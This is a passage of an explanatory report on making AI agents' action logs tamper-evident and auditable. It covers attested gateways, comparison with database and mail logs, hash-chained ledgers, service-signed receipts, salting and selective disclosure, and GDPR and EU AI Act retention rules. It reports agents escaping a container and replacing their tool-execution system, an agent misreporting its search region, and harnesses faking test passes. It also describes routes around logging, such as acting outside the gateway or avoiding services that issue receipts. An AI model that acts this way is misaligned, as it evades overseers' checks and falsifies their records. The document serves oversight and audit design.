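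Running the whole recorder inside a secure device protects more than keeping only the signing key there, because the company can't simply have the device sign a version of the record without r2. If the signed record shows a count of five calls and the company produces four receipts, the customer knows one is missing.

The company could still withhold a whole session. The gateway signs one record per session by default, but operators can configure it to sign one per call. A customer who doesn't know how many sessions there were won't notice a missing one. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, July 2026) reported that work to anchor each record in a transparency log was under way.

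Attestation also does not cover actions that bypass the gateway. Siddique says the evidence covers the gateway's boundary: the calls, the policy decisions and the policy in force. The tool server is outside that boundary, so a record can show what the gateway forwarded but not what the server then did. OPAQUE (2026) nevertheless quotes its chief executive as saying that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did", and cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to adopt it. In that incident, the OpenAI agents replaced part of the system that executed their tool calls. A TRACE gateway in front of that system could have recorded the original command while the machine behind it ran a different one.

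The hardware can also be compromised. According to Siddique, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company doesn't normally have if it rents a cloud server but does have if it runs the recorder in its own data centre. With an extracted key, the company could produce hardware evidence for a recorder that never ran. For this dispute, the customer would be better off with a recorder on hardware that a third party holds.

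A genuine report can also describe an unhelpful configuration. cMCP has a silent mode that evaluates calls but neither logs nor blocks them, and a development mode that signs records without any hardware evidence. A verifier should therefore check the hardware platform and the mode as well as the signature. The startup measurement provides little evidence of what happens to the software afterwards. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* calls continuous attestation at runtime "largely undefined" and offers a draft specification for it.

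The evidence that cMCP works is still limited. Siddique reports that its verifier has checked real hardware reports from an AMD machine on Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine on Google's. Those tests show that the verifier can read genuine reports, but they don't measure how many actions a capable agent could take without going through the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect attestation to make a gateway harder to bypass, but they expect stolen keys and side-channel leaks to remain risks.

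AgenTrust's documentation also describes an experimental Linux sandbox for the agent, with tests of ways to bypass it. The design needs this confinement because an attested gateway can record only the calls it receives. The sandbox would need to contain agents at least as capable as the ones that escaped OpenAI's container.

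## Comparing the log with records written by others

If the agent deletes the table through `cleanup.py`, the company's gateway has no record of the deletion, but the database may have one. A database with its audit log switched on records every deletion, whichever program sent the command. Such a database can act as a second writer, a party or component that keeps its own record of the agent's actions and that the author of the agent's log doesn't control. An auditor can compare the two records.

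### Matching entries in both directions

The auditor first looks in the company's log for each entry in the second record. An entry without a match suggests that the company's log omits an action. The auditor then looks in the second record for each entry in the company's log. If an entry has no match, somebody may have invented or changed it. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, these comparisons correspond to two standard tests in financial auditing, completeness and occurrence (every event in the books happened).

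In the five-receipt example, the auditor has the database's log of commands and the mail gateway's log of deliveries:

| Company's log | Other record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| nothing between r1 and r3 | database: deletion of `orders_acme` at 10:02:44 | omitted deletion |
| extra email at 10:01, warning of the deletion | mail gateway: no such email | invented email |
| r2 is a query | database: a deletion, and no query at that time | changed receipt |
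| r3 comes before r2 | mail gateway: email sent after 10:02:44 | changed order |

A changed receipt leaves the company's log with a query that the database never ran and without a deletion that the database recorded. The changed order of entries is harder to establish, because the database's and gateway's clocks have to agree to within a few seconds.

An unmatched entry is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. If the mail gateway lost some entries during a restart, a genuine receipt for an email would look invented. Each record also covers only its own kind of action, so the auditor would need the ticket system's log to check r0 and r4.

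The comparison has to cover the arguments of each call as well as the number of calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. The paper's design logs tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately from the agent. After each session, a program compares these logs with the agent's account and scores the account from 0 to 1. The score falls if the agent hid a call or made one up. The design is still being validated.

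### What agent frameworks record today

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed test of this approach in *Hearsay*. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept no such log.

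A language model scored the frameworks and found none that met the standard. It had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found none. Nobody checked this verdict by hand, but two people checked a sample of the others and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the researchers' target of 80%. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

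The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, which was predictable because it covers only what the harness wrote.

SWE-agent, another coding harness, gave a more informative result because nobody had modified it. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so when the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This explains 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two are unexplained.

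Most of the calls missing from the records were refused and never ran, but an investigator would still want to know that an agent had tried to delete a table. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### How well readers detect false records

The researchers also tested whether a careful reader could detect tampering from the record alone. They ran five coding harnesses on 14 tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They then copied 115 of the records and, in each copy, removed an entry, rewrote one or added a false one. Three models judged the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy.

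| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

None of these readers would be reliable enough for an audit. If one record in a hundred contained an alteration, Claude would flag about ten unaltered records for every altered one. However, these rates apply to careful forgeries. The researchers fixed their alteration script five times, until Claude could barely beat chance at picking the altered copy when shown both versions side by side.

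Omissions were especially hard to detect. For the aider runs, the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether each record was faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better on invented test results. Claude doubted all 14 of those records and DeepSeek doubted 11, probably because the records contained no output from the supposed test run. A stronger model might catch more inventions, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

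With the record, the models identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. In a smaller test, a majority of five volunteers identified the fault in 11 of 14 runs.

But the models overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Claude classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that 69% did. The gap was wider for DeepSeek (94% against 48%) and Gemini (96% against 41%). An auditor who uses a model to read logs shouldn't rely on the model's own rating of how well its conclusions are supported.

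### Testing a ledger kept outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that the harness can't write to. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Other software logs each process that starts and each file that changes. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public timestamp authority dates its newest hash.

A program then splits the harness's record into small units, such as one tool call's arguments or one tool's output, and looks for exact matches in the ledger. An omission check reports ledger units missing from the record, and a reverse check reports record units missing from the ledger. Each record format needs its own splitting rule, which is 15 to 26 lines long. Most formats also need a few exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

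| Test | Alterations found | Honest records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured, since the program could see the originals |
| New records from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the planned exemptions, 1 with later ones added |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
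| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

On the new records from DeepSeek runs, the checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten entries and 38 of 43 invented ones. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because some harnesses save the last tool output of a run but never send it to the model, so the proxy has no copy. The researchers had planned an exemption for this in one format, but they extended it to two others after reading the records, so the resulting figure of 1 in 115 is weak evidence.

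The GPT-5.5 runs are a better test because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run. The reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 honest records. The omission check reported missing text in 15 of them, but the missing text came from real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared each of 199 honest records with the ledger from a different run, and the reverse check flagged every one.

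A company connecting a new harness should still expect closer to 37 false alarms, because it would have to learn which differences don't indicate tampering before it could fix its own rules.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the reverse check would miss. The check caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. The researchers made a one-line repair after the first round, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second. It also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness, where the original had flagged none.

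The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The main limit is the range of tasks, which were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The ledger's record of the environment also covers only processes and files, so like other operating-system logs it would miss a deletion in a database on another machine. For a support agent, the database's own log would be more useful.

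### Copies held by the model provider

The researchers ran the ledger themselves, and whoever owns its database could rewrite it. To check it against an outside source, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched.

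In the running example, a provider's copy could show that the model asked to delete `orders_acme`, even if the company had removed r2 from all its own records. It wouldn't show whether the database carried out the request. The customer would probably need the company's cooperation or a court order to get the copy, because the company holds the account.

The provider must also be independent of the operator. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI both supplied the models and ran the agents, so its stored copies of the model calls would not have been an outside record.

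A record of model traffic also fails to expose tampering if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The harness's log therefore matched the model traffic recorded in the ledger. But the ledger also held the test process's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide, and caused no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

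In two of these runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude recognised this from the harness's record alone, but changed its answer to "fixed" when it also had the ledger. A second record can make a false account more convincing if the information in both records came from the same source. The commands that the OpenAI agents substituted posed a similar problem. An auditor would have needed a trustworthy record of what the machine ran.

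### Receipts signed by the service that the agent calls

The services that an agent calls, such as a mail provider, are in a good position to record its actions. Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposes in *Notarized Agents*, has each service sign a receipt for what it received. For the email in r3, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the mail service and presents an authorisation token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
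2. The service checks the token and either sends the email or refuses.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with the service's own key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public Merkle log with outside witnesses, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

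The receipt is labeled with a hash of the token. To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner retrieves all receipts with that label from the log, checks each signature and inclusion proof, and decrypts the contents. The owner can then compare them with the agent's own log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. In Figuera's tests, a receipt was 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds.

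Figuera designed Sello for an owner whose agent runs on someone else's infrastructure. In the running example, the software company both owns and runs the agent, so the customer would find only encrypted receipts in the log. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts for a regulator, and a contract could require them to do the same for the customer.

The service also has to be independent of the company. If the company runs its own database, it holds the database's signing key and can sign a false receipt for r2. Sello would work better for the email and the ticket if other companies host those systems.

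In most other receipt systems that Figuera surveys, the agent or the operator's side signs the receipt. Even a receipt called "bilateral" may be signed only by the operator's side. The one in Shotwell's *Building Bilateral Receipts for AI Agent Actions* has two signatures, both from the operator's own gateway.

### What service-signed receipts can miss

Sello depends on services agreeing to take part, and in May 2026 Figuera wrote that adoption was zero. Software is available, including a Python package from Sello that lets developers add receipts to a service's functions, but services have little reason to issue them. Figuera thinks this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems made payment depend on them, or if customers paid more for services that issue them.

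Payments may be the most practical starting point, because a limited version of such records already exists. x402 is a protocol for paying per web request, and its *Signed Offers & Receipts* extension has the server sign a receipt after each paid response. The receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but not the arguments or the result. It could show that an agent paid to use an email service, but not what the agent sent. The server returns the receipt to whoever made the request, so the agent's operator could discard it.

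Even if many services adopted Sello, an agent could avoid the ones that issue receipts. The owner would then see an empty log, as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular signals during a session, so that missing signals would raise suspicion. The current version of Sello doesn't include these signals, and the operator might be able to block them too.

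A service could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The best protection is to compare receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. A service can also sign the same event twice, so Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and token, describe the same action with the same input and output, and fall within the same second. This rule could cause two real, identical payments made within the same second to be counted as one.

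The log itself can withhold entries. If 20 receipts match the owner's request, the log could return 10 with valid inclusion proofs and say nothing about the others. Figuera lists three remedies:

- The log signs a statement that its answer is complete up to a given number of entries. It can still lie, but the owner has evidence against it if another receipt turns up.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. This is the most reliable method for a single log, but also the most expensive.
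- The service sends each receipt to several logs, and the owner searches all of them. A receipt then stays hidden only if every log withholds it.

Sello's current version guarantees none of these. Some receipts may also be hard to find for innocent reasons. Sigstore's public log, which Sello uses by default, may not support searches by token hash without extra software.

Encryption protects the contents of the receipts, but anyone who reads the log can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. A competitor could use this to estimate how often an agent calls a particular service.

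### Identifiers, shared accounts and privacy

Dai and colleagues could match exact text because the harness and the proxy handled the same messages. Matching an agent's receipt with a database command is harder because the two systems describe the action differently. The simplest solution is for the harness to attach an identifier, such as the operation number from the paired receipts, to the database command so that both logs contain it.

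Without an identifier, the auditor has to match entries by time and content. This can fail if two emails are identical or if the mail system tries to deliver one email twice. Some logs also lack the details needed for matching. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that an IETF working group's draft on identity for AI agents lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but doesn't require arguments such as an email's recipient.

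The deletion by `cleanup.py` wouldn't have an operation number. If the company required one for every deletion by an agent, the missing number would be useful evidence. An auditor could search the database log for deletions without a number and ask about each one.

The agent also needs its own database account. If it shares a login with the support staff, a deletion that appears in the database's records but not in the agent's log could be the work of a person, as with the fourth email at the invented law firm. A separate login helps only if the agent can't find anyone else's password, so the database should also record which machine and program each connection came from.

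When agents from several organisations work together, somebody has to coordinate the identifiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent. It makes sense for that operator to assign the identifiers, but somebody else should compare the records because the operator may be a party to the dispute.

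A second record also creates another copy of sensitive data. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay* would contain everything that passed between a support agent and its model, including customers' messages. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict. To check r2, an auditor might need only the time, login, command type, table name and operation number.

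### When one operator controls both records

Vispute and Kadam's logs run within the same deployment as the agent. They can expose a hijacked agent or a faulty harness, but they don't stop the operator from changing both records. Changing both is harder if a different team keeps the second record, because more people would have to cooperate, but the customer still has to trust the company as a whole.

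The company can reduce this problem by sealing the database log separately and sending its checkpoints to outside witnesses. To hide the deletion, it would then have to falsify both records before sealing them.

Records held by other organisations are better evidence, and some actions leave them automatically:

| Action | Possible second record | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| r0 and r4: read and close the ticket | ticket system's log | the ticket system's host |
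| r1 and r2: query the database and delete the table | database log | the company, unless an outside provider keeps its own log |
| r3: send the email | mail provider's log, or the customer's mailbox | the mail provider or the customer |

The deletion matters most to the customer, but its second record, the database log, is the one the company is most likely to control. A customer who stores important data with the company should therefore ask for an independently held database log when the contract begins. The customer already has a second record of the email in their own mailbox, including its arrival time.

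## Storage, privacy and record-keeping law

The customer can use a root saved in September to detect a change made to the log in October, but nobody can read r2 from that root. To prove which table the agent deleted, the customer needs the receipt, its inclusion proof, a trusted checkpoint and the payload. The payload contains the full arguments and results, which the receipt represents only by a hash. The company usually holds most of these items, and privacy law may require it to delete some of them.

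### What remains provable when something is lost

Bindschaedler and colleagues store short event records separately from the encrypted payloads. Each record contains a sequence number, the tool's name, the time and a hash of the payload. A verifier can confirm that a record is unaltered using the record and its proof, but also needs the decrypted payload to check what the agent did.

For r2, each loss has a different effect:

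| Missing item | What the customer can still show |
|---|---|
| Payload | the log records a `delete_table` call at 10:02:44, but not which table |
| Inclusion proof | the company signed r2, and anyone with the leaf hashes can compute a new proof |
| Checkpoint | the company signed r2, but not that r2 was in the log |
| Recorder's public key | r2 lies under the root, but not who signed it |
| Receipt | almost nothing, because the payload alone matches no hash in the tree |

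The inclusion proof is the easiest item to replace. The five leaf hashes take up 160 bytes and a million take up 32 megabytes, so an outsider has room to keep them all.

A lost payload usually cannot be recovered. The customer could test guesses against the hash in r2, but this works only if it is a plain hash and the customer can guess the text exactly. It would not recover the hundreds of rows that the query in r1 might have returned.

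Anchoring the log in a blockchain preserves only the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the payloads, proofs and decryption keys. In the example, the company should send the customer each receipt that concerns the customer's data, and its payload, soon after the action. Witnesses need only the checkpoints. If a payload contains other people's data, an independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy and a key that the company cannot withdraw.

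These copies must be stored outside the company before a dispute begins. Otherwise the company could keep every payload except the one for r2 and blame a disk failure. The contract should also specify what happens if the company can't produce a payload it promised to keep.

### Why a plain hash does not hide a phone number

Suppose that r1 looked up a person by phone number, and that the receipt contains the SHA-256 hash of `{"phone":"+12025550147"}`. North American numbers have ten digits, so there are at most ten billion candidates. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so an attacker can hash every candidate in seconds and see which one matches, without reversing the hash function. The same method works on email addresses from a marketing list, round payment amounts and yes-or-no answers.

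A salt prevents this. The recorder generates at least 16 random bytes for each value and hashes the two together:

```
plain:    H(phone)             about 10^10 candidates
salted:   H(salt || phone)     2^128 possible salts for each candidate
```

Without the salt, someone who guesses the right number can't confirm it. The salt therefore has to stay secret, unlike the salts in a password database, which are normally stored with the hashes and force an attacker to work on each password separately.

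A keyed hash also stops outsiders from guessing the original value, but if one key covers the whole log, the same phone number always produces the same hash. An outsider could then see that two receipts concern the same person. A fresh salt for every value hides the repetition, and the leak of one salt exposes only one value.

The length of the salt needs to be fixed or recorded as well. If the recorder puts a salt of any length in front of the value, a dishonest company can commit to a refund of 500 with a 17-byte salt that ends in the character "1". It can later present the first 16 bytes as the salt and 1500 as the amount, and the hash will match. Farley avoids this in the draft's tree of fields by hashing a JSON object that labels the salt and the value separately. The draft also describes hashing each field separately using plain concatenation, with salts of 16 bytes or more, so anyone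 verifying those hashes should accept only one salt length.

Farley's format can also leak tool arguments. It forbids raw arguments in receipts, but an optional field for large payloads lets the issuer include the first 256 characters as a preview. The arguments of r2 are 23 characters long, so a preview would reveal all of them.

### Disclosing one field of a receipt

The company may be willing to show the customer which table the agent deleted but not which employee approved it. Farley's optional commitment mode allows this with a small Merkle tree inside the receipt. Each leaf holds one field's name, value and salt, and the leaves follow the alphabetical order of the names. The tree follows the same rules as the log's. If the company commits to four fields of r2, the recorder computes:

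```
g0 = leaf for "agent"         g1 = leaf for "approver"
g2 = leaf for "arguments"     g3 = leaf for "rule"

g01         = H(0x01 || g0  || g1)
g23         = H(0x01 || g2  || g3)
fields root = H(0x01 || g01 || g23)
```

The receipt contains only the fields root, which the recorder signs with the rest of the receipt. To disclose the arguments, the company sends the customer the arguments field's name, value and salt, its position (2), the number of fields (4) and the hashes g3 and g01. The customer checks these against the fields root in the signed receipt, as with an inclusion proof for the log.

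The proof gives the customer g3, the hash of the rule field. Each field has its own salt, so the customer can't use g3 to test guesses about the rule. Each field's name is part of its leaf, which stops the company from passing off one field's value as another's.

A Merkle tree is unnecessary for most receipts. SD-JWT, a 2025 standard for signed web tokens, lists the salted hashes of the fields without a tree, and Farley recommends it for deployments that only need selective disclosure of token fields. With four fields, a tree replaces 128 bytes of hashes with 32, which hardly justifies the extra code, though the saving grows with the number of fields.

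Salts and proofs don't control what happens to a field after it is disclosed. Farley leaves expiry dates and limits on the recipient to a future version, so the customer could pass the field to anyone, along with proof that it is genuine.

### A separate key for every event

Bindschaedler and colleagues disclose whole events instead. The recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then a key for each event from the batch key, using a standard key-derivation function called HKDF:

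```
batch key K7     = HKDF(master secret, batch 7)
event key for r2 = HKDF(K7, identifier of r2)
```

An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys and can't derive any others. But a court that orders the company to hand over the batch key can read every payload in the batch. The researchers therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the company cooperates.

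In this design, the event record contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, and the description mentions no salt. Even if the payload is encrypted, anyone who holds the record could test guesses against the hash. This could reveal a short, routine payload, but full payloads include results and other details that are hard to predict. Adding a random value to each payload before hashing would prevent this guessing.

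### Why a partial disclosure is never the whole story

If the company discloses r0, r1, r3 and r4 with valid proofs, the customer can tell that one entry is missing and ask for it, because the signed checkpoint gives a total of five. In a log with a million entries from many customers, the total doesn't help, because the customer doesn't know how many of the undisclosed entries concern their data. Inclusion proofs can show that particular deletions are in the log, but not that there were no others.

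A company can also disclose only part of a receipt, for example by showing that a data-rights check succeeded while withholding a provenance check that failed. Farley's draft forbids verifiers to infer from the disclosed entries that no others exist. It also requires a company that discloses such a check to include its source, since "satisfied" with no source would give false assurance.

An auditor allowed to read every receipt could search for other deletions and report the number to the customer without revealing anyone else's data. That number would cover only actions that the recorder logged.

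### Deleting personal data from an append-only log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and often when the person asks. A Merkle log can accommodate this if personal data stays in the payloads. Suppose that r1 contains a salted hash, c1, of the query's result:

```
before:   r1 contains c1     store contains salt and result
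after:    r1 contains c1     store contains neither
          h1 and the root are unchanged
```

Every signature, link and proof still verifies, because each depends on c1 and not on the result. The company can no longer prove what the query returned, and neither can anyone else unless they kept a copy.

Deletion is harder if a name appears in the receipt, because removing it would invalidate the signature and change the leaf hash. The company could delete the whole receipt, keep its leaf hash h1, and still compute proofs for the other four receipts. But an auditor could then no longer check r1 or tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. Recorders should therefore keep names, addresses and free text out of receipts.

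Some companies prefer to destroy the encryption key rather than the encrypted payload, since backups may contain many copies of the payload. This doesn't work for single events in the key scheme above, because anyone with the master secret can derive the event key again. The company would need to delete every copy of the encrypted payload or give each event an independent random key. As a compromise for salts, Farley allows the recorder to derive all the salts for one person from one secret. Erasing that secret makes all the hashes about that person unusable at once, without affecting anyone else's.

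A company could destroy the payload of r2 and cite privacy as an excuse. That excuse would be weak once the customer has complained, because the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data needed for legal claims. Before then, selective deletion would be easier to spot if the company had a fixed retention schedule and logged the date and legal ground of each deletion.

### Whether the remaining hash satisfies the GDPR

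Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the leftover hash is still personal data. The most detailed official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, finalized in July 2026, treat even a salted hash as personal data. The EDPB adds that once the company deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt was strong and never leaked and the hash function remains unbroken. It considers unsalted, unkeyed hashes generally insufficient for a public blockchain.

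Another passage in the guidelines also supports the method, describing an entry that has lost all its meaning but remains on the chain so that others can verify the rest. This closely matches c1's role after the deletion. But the guidelines also advise against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, and state that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply. Their most confident statements are about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. A salted SHA-256 hash is not perfectly hiding, because its secrecy depends on the search being infeasible.

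It is also unclear how far this guidance applies to an agent log. The guidelines partly exclude blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself, though they suggest the same safeguards could be useful there. A company that keeps its own log and publishes only roots is in a better position than one that puts a hash of each payload on a public chain, because the second company can never remove those hashes.

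In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declines to recognise specific cryptographic approaches as fully compliant and classes requests to do so as misinterpretations of its text. It also rejects the view that a blockchain's immutability overrides the GDPR.

Whether a hash is personal data may depend on who holds it. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. An independent witness that holds only a root has no realistic way to identify anyone from it, but the company can link r1 to a person for as long as it keeps the payload. If the witness works on the company's behalf, the data is assessed from the company's perspective under the draft.

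The rest of the receipt is probably a bigger problem than the hash. If r1 still contains a ticket number, the company can look up the ticket and find the person, even after destroying the payload and the salt. Companies should check which other records a receipt could lead to, and either delete those links or treat the receipt as personal data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*), a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. The article does not specify a cryptographic method, file format or outside witness, so an ordinary text log could comply.

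Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of Asqav, acknowledges that the Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs but argues that a log someone could silently alter has no value as evidence. That is too strong, because courts and auditors can compare an ordinary log with other records. Still, a company with a Merkle log and an outside witness would face far fewer questions about whether its log had been altered.

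Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. A company that destroyed its payloads after a week and kept only hashes would probably defeat the purpose of these rules, since nobody can investigate a risk from hashes. A better approach is to keep readable logs for at least six months and then delete payloads on a schedule. A customer might not discover a missing table until a year later, so contracts should require longer retention for irreversible actions.

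These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, postponed them from August 2026. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that filters job applications or scores applicants for credit is probably high-risk, but one that only answers support tickets probably isn't.

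### Standards still in preparation

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging for AI systems in general. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and ISO's catalogue page lists it as under publication.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. Its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, reports that the standard is intended to be harmonised under the AI Act, so companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and has clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. These clauses all begin on the same page as the next chapter, so they are probably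 too short to contain detailed rules on hashes, keys or witnesses.

The clearest demand for tamper evidence comes from outside EU law, in an IETF working group's draft on agent identity known as AIMS. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that the draft states, "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". AIMS builds on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. As a working-group document, AIMS has more standing than the individual receipt drafts, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. A buyer who cites AIMS in a contract should also require an outside party to keep the checkpoints, since a hash chain alone doesn't stop the operator from rewriting the log.
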